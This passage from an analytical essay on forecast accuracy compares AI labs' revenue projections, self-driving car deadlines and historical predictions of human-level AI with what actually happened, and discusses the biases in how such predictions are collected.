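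The 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008, because the hundreds of people who answered each survey were all forecasting the same return, and one-year periods that start three months apart mostly overlap. Allowing for the overlap, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, and the result is still far below 80 percent.

Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the people invited answered. The researchers found no sign that more overconfident executives were more likely to reply. To test whether poor arithmetic explained the results, they also asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower ranges. A later study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki found that outcomes also fell inside Japanese chief executives' one-year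 80 percent ranges 36.3 percent of the time.

A bigger doubt is whether this applies to a company's own business, since finance chiefs don't control the stock market and forecasting it isn't their job. Ben-David and colleagues did find that those who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. But the researchers judged the project ranges against benchmarks such as how much the company's past returns had varied, not against how the projects turned out. Finance chiefs are therefore likely to be overconfident about their own projects too, but the study doesn't show how often actual returns would fall outside their ranges.

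In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. After a return fell outside a finance chief's range, that person's next range was wider. As a group, their best guesses were right on average, but their ranges remained far too narrow. When an executive gives a confident range for something outside the company's control, there is therefore more reason to widen the range than to move its middle.

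### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

A lab's future revenue is harder to predict than its spending, because customers decide how much they will buy. Revenue has also been harder to check, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to publish its accounts while it was privately owned. Most of their revenue projections are known only from leaks to outlets such as The Information, Reuters and the New York Times. Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's results still come mostly from leaks, so checking its forecasts usually means comparing one leak with another.

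The first table covers annual revenue, the amount a lab earns in a calendar year.

| Lab and year | Projected revenue | Date and source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1bn | December 2022, leaked | about $3.7bn |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $11.6bn | September 2024, leaked | about $13bn |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $29.4bn | March 2025, leaked | about $17bn in the second and third quarters |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.2bn, or $3.7bn in an optimistic case | February 2025, leaked | $2.6bn by September |
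| Anthropic, 2026 | up to $18bn | January 2026, leaked | $33.3bn by September |

Every one of these projections was too low or looks likely to be. Anthropic's 2025 revenue had passed its base case by the end of September. If the last quarter matched the third, the year's total was about $4 billion, which is above the optimistic case. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $17 billion in the three months to September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By the end of the third quarter, it had earned nearly twice its January forecast for the whole year.

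The labs also give investors a run rate, which is the revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. A lab that earns $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion in the past year. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its annual revenue, so the two should be in separate tables.

| Lab and date | Projected run rate | Date and source | Outcome |
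|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | over $0.85bn | December 2023, leaked | about $1bn |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | over $20bn | November 2025, public | over $20bn |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9bn | October 2025, leaked | over $9bn by January |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 | $20bn–26bn | October 2025, leaked | $68bn, from third-quarter revenue |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | over $50bn | mid-2026, leaked | very likely met |
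| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $62bn | December 2026, leaked | about $50bn |

Sam Altman's is the only public projection in either table, and he made it less than two months before the date it covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports the July 2026 figure, which also had a short horizon. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $46 billion a year and growing fast. Both targets could have been sincere estimates, or they could have been set low so they would be easy to beat.

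OpenAI's last target is the one it clearly missed. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the run rate was about 20 percent below internal expectations and had barely changed in two months. A month earlier, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue was up by nearly half and had almost tripled in a year.

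OpenAI can miss that target and still beat its March 2025 forecast for 2026. At a steady run rate of $50 billion, it would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. Adding the second and third quarters brings the total to about $29 billion, not counting the first quarter.

The figures are rather imprecise. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was around $50 billion. Growth during the quarter could explain the gap, but so could a generous method of calculation, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate.

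Comparisons of the labs' revenue have a similar problem. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, the labs seem to count some sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one lab may record $100 and the other $80. In December 2025 Dario Amodei thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue (Fortune, 2026), and by the second quarter of 2026 it had, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's roughly $7 billion. The accounting difference could explain some of that lead, but probably not most of it.

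### What a boom hides

The labs' long-range revenue forecasts were too low, whereas Choi found that companies' long-range profit forecasts tend to be too high. That doesn't mean AI labs are unusually modest, because a lab that predicts every year that its revenue will triple will look cautious if demand quadruples and reckless if demand only doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic are also two of the most successful AI companies, and a fair sample would include start-ups that showed investors equally steep growth projections and then closed.

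A study by Hand and Dávila, described in IESE Insight, found that private companies backed by venture capital often biased their forecasts and sometimes deliberately made them too low. The size of the bias depended on how far ahead the company was forecasting and what kind of assets it had. An AI lab that wants to raise money again next year may also prefer a target it can beat.

Forecasts that are too low can still be expensive. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing capacity it bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A lab that expected the demand could have ordered more capacity earlier. Costs can also exceed forecasts. According to Forlini, OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned.

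The long-range forecasts will face a much harder test over the next few years. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn that much revenue, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing quickly.

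## Self-driving cars: a dated record across many companies

Forecasts about self-driving cars come from a better mix of winners and losers than the revenue forecasts, which come from two successful AI labs. In the 2010s, carmakers, internet companies and a taxi-app company predicted dates for roughly the same technology. Several have since given up, and nearly all of the predictions can now be checked.

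Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. According to Communications of the ACM's *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, a Level 3 car does all the driving, but only in narrow conditions such as slow traffic on approved roads, and the driver remains the backup. A Level 4 car needs no human backup but works only in certain places or weather, and a Level 5 car would work anywhere, according to IEEE Spectrum. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are Level 4. The "Full Self-Driving" software that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2 despite its name, because the owner has to supervise it. A company that promises "self-driving cars" without giving a level could therefore mean very different products.

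### Fifteen promises

Most of the early promises in this table appear in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) or in similar retrospectives by Gizmodo Australia and IEEE Spectrum. The delay factors use months for promises with a known month and whole years for the others. A plus sign marks a minimum where the promised event still hadn't happened.

| Speaker and year | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Delay factor |
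|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | driverless taxis open to the public in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Tesla, 2013 | make self-driving cars | 2016 | owners still have to watch the road | 4.3+ |
| Baidu, 2015 | sell self-driving cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | runs driverless taxis instead | 2.2+ |
| Toyota, 2015 | self-driving cars | 2020 | missed | 2.2+ |
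| Nissan, 2015 | self-driving cars | 2020 | missed | 2.2+ |
| Lyft, 2016 | most rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | gave up its own self-driving project in 2021 | 2.0+ |
| Ford, 2016 | mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | left its self-driving venture in 2022 | 2.0+ |
| Honda, 2017 | a Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | arrived in March 2021 | 1.1 |
| General Motors, 2018 | mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | stopped funding robotaxis at Cruise, its self-driving division, in 2024 | 8+ |
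| Tesla, 2019 | make a car without a steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Cybercab, in 2026 | 3.5 |
| Aurora, 2021 | driverless trucking business | 2023 | first driverless trucks in spring 2025 | 1.5 |
| Aurora, 2021 | driverless taxi business | 2024 | never launched | 1.7+ |
| Tesla, July 2025 | robotaxis available to half the US population | end of 2025 | a handful of cities in July 2026 | 3+ |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 1 million rides a week | end of 2026 | over half a million in November | open |
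| Tesla, January 2026 | robotaxis in seven more metro areas | June 2026 | three on time, five by late July | 1.1+ |

Fourteen of these deadlines have passed, and the companies met none of them in full. A lenient scorer could count the promise by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as met, which would make it 1 in 14. By 2017 Google's project, now called Waymo, was giving rides to selected residents of Phoenix, and those people did experience a self-driving car, though a safety driver still sat behind the wheel. Toyota's promise seems to have been about highway driving, and a car that changes lanes while the driver watches might satisfy the loosest reading of it.

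Honda came closest to keeping its promise, delivering its car three months late. Rinehart lists Honda among the companies that promised self-driving cars by 2020, but Gizmodo Australia specifies that it promised a Level 3 car, which still needs a driver. That was much less than Ford or General Motors had promised.

The industry's true hit rate was probably above zero, because writers who collect failed predictions tend to leave out successful ones. Gizmodo Australia does quote an accurate prediction from the consultancy McKinsey, which wrote in 2017 that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only in specific areas, and that validating them might take years. Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area three years later. McKinsey's forecast may have been more accurate because the firm wasn't selling a car.

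### Counting Musk once or many times

Elon Musk and Tesla already take up four rows of the table and could fill many more. Communications of the ACM lists forecasts of full autonomy that Musk made in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Adding those four forecasts to the table gives 0 hits out of 18, while counting each company only once gives 0 out of 10.

The hit rate is the same, but it looks more certain with the longer list. If ten independent promises all fail, the true hit rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. With 18 promises, the limit falls to 15 percent. That extra certainty is mostly unjustified, because it comes largely from one man repeatedly misjudging the same problem. Even the ten companies weren't really independent, because they were all relying on similar technology in the same few years.

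The average delay factor depends much more than the median on how many of Musk's forecasts are counted. If only each company's earliest promise is counted, and each unfulfilled promise is given its minimum delay factor, the average is 2.7 and the median is 2.1. If Musk's four other forecasts are each assumed to have given Tesla one year, their delay factors are at least 9, 7, 6 and 5, because owners still have to supervise their cars. Adding them raises the average to 3.9 but the median only to 2.2. General Motors also raises the average, mainly because it gave itself just one year. The median is therefore the better summary, and it means that the typical company needed at least twice as long as it announced. The average for the four promises that companies eventually fulfilled is only 1.9.

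Since 2025 Musk's deadlines have been months away instead of years, which makes it easier to see whether he is learning. Fortune reported in April 2025 that he was promising a robotaxi launch in June, and he had said the rides would be fully autonomous. The service opened in Austin on time, but with a safety driver in the passenger seat, according to Fortune (2025). In July he expected robotaxis to reach half the US population by the end of the year. By October the year-end target was 8 to 10 metro areas, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla missed both targets.

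In January 2026 Tesla planned to enter seven more metro areas by the end of June. CTV News reported that it entered three of them (43 percent) on time and announced two more three weeks after the deadline, the day before its July earnings call, which brought the total to 71 percent. Tesla's targets had become smaller and its misses narrower, which suggests learning, although in April Musk had also forecast robotaxis in a dozen states by the end of the year (Electrek, 2026). In July Tesla had cars without safety monitors only in Texas and Florida, according to Smart Cities Dive.

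One Tesla date seems to have been about right. In October 2025 the company expected to start making the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, in the second quarter of 2026. By July 2026, employees were riding in Cybercabs at the Austin factory.

### From a demonstration to a service

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. None of the 15 entries finished, and the best drove about 7 miles. A team from Stanford won the following year. Rinehart dates Waymo's first fully driverless ride on public roads to 2015 and the start of its public service to 2020. Waymo took another five and a half years to reach half a million paid rides a week.

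A self-driving service needs to be far more reliable than a car that only has to complete one demonstration. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles. It would complete a 10-mile demonstration without a serious mistake 999 times out of 1,000, and the audience would reasonably think the problem was solved. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the same error rate, they would have made about 3,300 serious mistakes in those three months.

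Even a mature service needs some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they can advise a stuck car or map a way around an obstacle, but they don't steer. Viewers of a short demonstration wouldn't learn how often the cars need this help.

Companies can also stage demonstrations. In October 2016 Tesla released a video in which a Model X appeared to drive itself through streets and then park. Tesla stated in the opening text that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work, was questioned under oath about the video in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He testified that the car had followed a route Tesla mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a test car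 had hit a fence while trying to park without a driver, Reuters reported in January 2023. He said Tesla wanted to show what it could build into its cars, not what customers could already use.

Rinehart calls the witness, Elluswamy, a former engineer, but he was still answering analysts' questions for Tesla in July 2026. The video gave viewers a false idea of how close the product was, even though it was a claim about the present, which usually deserves more trust than a forecast. Ten years later, Tesla owners still have to supervise their cars.

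### Why the dates slipped

The main technical reason for the delays is edge cases, rare situations that developers haven't trained the system to handle. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, Rinehart writes, and the person meant to be monitoring the car was watching television on a phone. Mistakes also repeat across a fleet, because every car runs the same software. Two Waymo cars once hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other.

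These problems have continued at a much larger scale. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because a software defect had led some to drive onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. In November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. Nobody was hurt in the latest incidents, but the company stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

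Waymo reports that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but a car that is much safer than a person on average can still be worse at recognizing a construction zone.

Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles of driving. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo reached that distance only in the spring of 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even these miles are hard to interpret, because Waymo's software and cars keep changing.

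Regulation explains some of the recent delays. Waymo needed state approval in August 2026 to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Federal regulators have also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards. But regulation is a poor explanation for the misses of 2019 to 2021, because Ford and General Motors didn't have a finished driverless car that needed only a permit. Arizona had also passed laws to attract self-driving companies, and 15 states enacted laws on the technology in 2018 alone.

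Many companies gave up on self-driving cars because of the cost. By one estimate in Rinehart's article, the industry had invested at least $160 billion by late 2022. Uber got rid of its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft followed in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen abandoned their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. A delay can lead to cancellation because the company has to keep paying its engineers for longer than planned. Waymo survived partly because its owner, Alphabet, could afford the losses. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

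Tesla's executives changed their explanation of how robotaxis would expand. In April 2025 Musk told investors that once robotaxis worked in a few American cities, they could work anywhere in the country. Fifteen months later Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said the company was expanding city by city because the rules differed, and its finance chief mentioned problems with operations as well as software.

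### The services in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in October 2026. It had at least 3,800 robotaxis in September, about 1,200 of them around San Francisco (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). The company says it now provides more than half a million rides a week. State data show about 357,000 a week in California alone in September.

Waymo is very likely to miss its target of 1 million weekly rides by the end of December, because it would have to almost double its volume in a few weeks without using freeways. Waymo originally said it was "on a path" to that figure in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). By February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was saying it would reach the target, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

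Hong also describes Waymo's plan for new cities as a much stronger promise than the company made. Waymo (2026) wrote of "laying the groundwork" for rides in over 20 additional cities that year, while Hong describes the plan as expanding into more than 20. The service grew from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities in October, which is fast but would still fall short of opening in more than 20 new cities.

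Tesla is much further behind. Its robotaxis had driven a total of nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a safety monitor, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results. Waymo had driven about 135 times as far by June. Tesla's total was growing quickly, up from 380,000 miles in July. Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3.

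The Chinese company Baidu never sold consumers the car it promised for 2020, but in October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week from its taxi service, Apollo Go. Waymo had reached about the same volume that April.

### Late, or late and then fast?

The median delay factor of at least 2 gives some support to people who conclude from this record that AI timelines in general should be several times longer, but all of these promises concern one technology, so they are weak evidence about any other. Even among these companies, the delay factors ranged from 1.1 for Honda to more than 8 for General Motors, so no single multiplier would have corrected every projection. Doubling the projected time would have made Honda's projection much less accurate and left General Motors' far too optimistic.

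Others think the technology arrived late and then spread quickly. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. They doubled about every six and a half months. At that pace Waymo would have reached about 1.3 million a week by the end of 2026, so its target of 1 million didn't look reckless in March.

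Growth then slowed sharply. Weekly rides in California were only 8 percent higher in September than in April, and 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove there in the third quarter had no rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but cars preparing for new areas and the earlier freeway pause could also explain the empty miles. The second reading therefore fits 2024 and 2025 well but most of 2026 badly. It also rests mainly on Waymo, which is tiny by the standards of the old forecasts. According to Gizmodo Australia, Business Insider forecast in 2016 that there would be a fleet of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, although it didn't expect all of them to be fully autonomous.

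The two readings partly describe different events. Google's first public driverless service took 1.6 times as long as Brin had suggested, a fairly modest delay. Widespread use is taking much longer, and its total delay is still unknown. A reader in 2016 should have been far more sceptical of the dates for mass production. By 2020, some journalists had become pessimistic. A Business Insider story, for example, suggested that total autonomy could be decades away. That may still be true of Level 5, but anyone who took it to mean that driverless taxis were decades away was proved wrong within months.

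AI models that run only as software can spread much faster than robotaxis. Waymo needs a car, charging and maintenance for every few passengers, and often a new permit for each area. An AI lab can release a chatbot to millions of people on the same day, even while it still makes mistakes, because users can check an answer or ask again, whereas a robotaxi's mistake can cause a crash. The driving record is therefore a weak guide to when a model will first solve a kind of maths problem or write a working program, and Musk's inaccurate dates for self-driving cars don't settle how to treat his forecasts of general AI.

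The self-driving record is a better guide to when companies will let AI work unsupervised in places where one mistake is expensive. An AI agent that handles payments correctly 999 times out of 1,000 will look excellent in a demonstration, like the car on its 10-mile route. But a bank that used it to process a million payments a day would get a thousand wrong every day. The bank could ask staff to check every payment, as Tesla asks owners to watch the road, but it would save much less labour than it expected from the demonstration.

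## Predictions about AI from 1957 to 2022

Researchers were predicting human-level AI half a century before carmakers began promising driverless cars. Writers often quote these early predictions to show that AI is always overhyped, though some of the best-known quotations are misdated or leave out important context, and one may be invented.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

On November 14, 1957, the economist Herbert Simon addressed a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, his collaborator on one of the first AI programs. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. Sullivan reviewed them in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), published the year one of them came true.

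| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| a computer will hold the world chess title, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | 4.0 |
| a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a 60-year-old problem in algebra, in 1996 | 3.9 for proving alone |
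| a computer will compose music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | no agreed date | unclear |
| "most theories in psychology" will be computer programs or statements about them | computer models became influential, but most theories never took this form | none |

All four predictions missed their deadline. Sullivan points out that the program that proved the Robbins conjecture hadn't discovered it, since a mathematician had posed the problem in the 1930s. AI systems that both find and prove important results didn't appear until the 2020s, so this prediction took more than six times as long to come true as Simon and Newell had allowed.

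Simon made an even more famous prediction that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The prediction was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. Simon went on to write that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That prediction has held up well, since in 2026 AI writes software and proves theorems while people still operate most excavators.

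The quotation that may be invented comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. According to the histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

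That doesn't settle the matter, because people whose forecasts fail have a reason to disown them. It is safest to leave the quotation out of Minsky's record, but his record is little better without it. Nobody disputes that he wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His 1970 central date was 15 years later than his 1959 one, and all three dates were 16 to 24 years away when he gave them.

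These men were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. No such computer existed 50 years later, in 2022, so the most sceptical group was right, though perhaps by only a few years, since people now argue about whether current models have reached that level.

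### The Fifth Generation and Watson

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that could hold conversations, reason from large stores of knowledge and translate documents. Because Japan had to fund the project, it had more to lose from a wrong prediction than a professor would. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser cites, American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

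The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. Its engineers met one of its goals by building parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. But ordinary computers were improving so fast that few companies wanted specialized ones, and the government eventually gave the software away. Good machine translation and fluent conversation arrived 25 to 30 years after the project's deadline. They came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, a method the project hadn't pursued.

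Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, more modest products that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Some did what their makers promised. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon began promoting it as an adviser to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build a system that would recommend cancer treatments. University of Texas auditors later found that the hospital had spent $62 million on the project, including consultants' fees, without using the system to treat patients. The auditors didn't assess the quality of the system's advice.

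Other hospitals did use a version of Watson trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of the business, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. Many doctors now look up treatments with AI, but they use language models, which work very differently from Watson.

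A quiz show, like a short demonstration drive, is a weak test of how a system will perform in real use. Every question has one known answer, and a wrong answer only loses points. In cancer care, patients' records are often incomplete, and specialists may disagree about the right treatment.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, a period that ended this autumn.

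The American job market for radiologists grew instead. Training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, about 1,200, and the Mayo Clinic had about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hospitals were using the technology during this growth. Mayo had more than 250 AI models in use, many of them in radiology, and about three quarters of the AI medical devices that US regulators had authorized were for radiology.

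Whether Hinton's forecast failed depends on which job he meant. For some individual tasks, he was right within five years. In a Google study published in January 2020, an AI system beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice about training was clearly wrong, because it assumed that software that reads scans well would replace radiologists.

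Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and carry out procedures. Suppose reading scans takes 40 percent of a radiologist's time and software halves that time. This saves 20 percent of the day, so the radiologist can handle 25 percent more patients. If demand for scans grows by more than 25 percent, the hospital still needs more radiologists. Forecasts about what AI can do should therefore be scored separately from forecasts about jobs.

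### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Individual stories like these can't show how often AI predictions fail. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with risks from AI, had found them by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the speaker gave a range.

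The paper's best-known result is that experts did no better than anyone else. Of the 62 predictions it labelled as expert, 34 percent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 percent of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper also found little support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

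Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether the speaker was an expert. They apparently used a column for whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Good, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

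Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's actual field. The first two columns of figures below come from this new analysis. The median dates come from *Group Differences in AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for.

| Speakers | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
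| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The people trying to build human-level AI expected it much sooner than most. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work. Nobody can tell from these figures which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived.

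The similarity between failed predictions and all predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so short-range predictions are overrepresented among the failures. For example, suppose 30 people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and a third of each group say AI will arrive within 10 years, a third within 20 and a third within 30. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, 60 of the 90 predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those 60, compared with a third of all 90.

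Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument has held up better. They argue that people become good at a task when they quickly find out whether they were right, and that someone who predicts AI 20 years ahead gets no such feedback. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new idea. They compare predicting when a new idea will arrive to predicting when a famous mathematical conjecture will be proved, which mathematicians seldom try to do.

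Research on technology forecasts in general fits this account. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins compared several hundred forecasts in 2013 and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts beat long-range ones, and forecasts based on quantitative trends beat those based on judgment. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but trend-based forecasts were better at predicting when. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but it happened 30 years later than they expected. When forecasts in the 2013 study got the date wrong, they were as likely to be too late as too early, so the study doesn't support automatically pushing every date back.

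Accuracy also varies by field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 study by Richard Albright, a panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

### Famous failures and forgotten forecasts

Collections of predictions also depend on what people choose to say and what others write down, and someone who predicts that little will happen for 20 years rarely gets a headline. After Simon and Newell's article appeared, the mathematician Richard Bellman mocked it in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. His advice to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet was "Never make negative predictions."

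In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote of programs modelled on nerve cells that he did "not expect too much in the way of spectacular results" within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He was right, but few people quote him. The *Marvin Minsky* page on Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed predictions, presents the quotation attributed to Minsky in *Life* as fact and doesn't mention that he denied it.

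Record-keepers can add to the problem. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the original collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also seems to have counted the whole 1972 survey as one entry, giving it the same weight as a single remark by Minsky. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which are less affected by these biases, and estimated very roughly that the statements gave dates less than a decade too early.

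The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted a cleaned version with 65 predictions and found that about 70 percent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The sample's failure rate is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

### Go, proteins and language models

People also like to retell the predictions of sceptics who were proved wrong, so selection works in the other direction too. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or longer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. That was 19 years after Hut's remark and less than two after Coulom's,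 so both estimates were about five times the actual wait.

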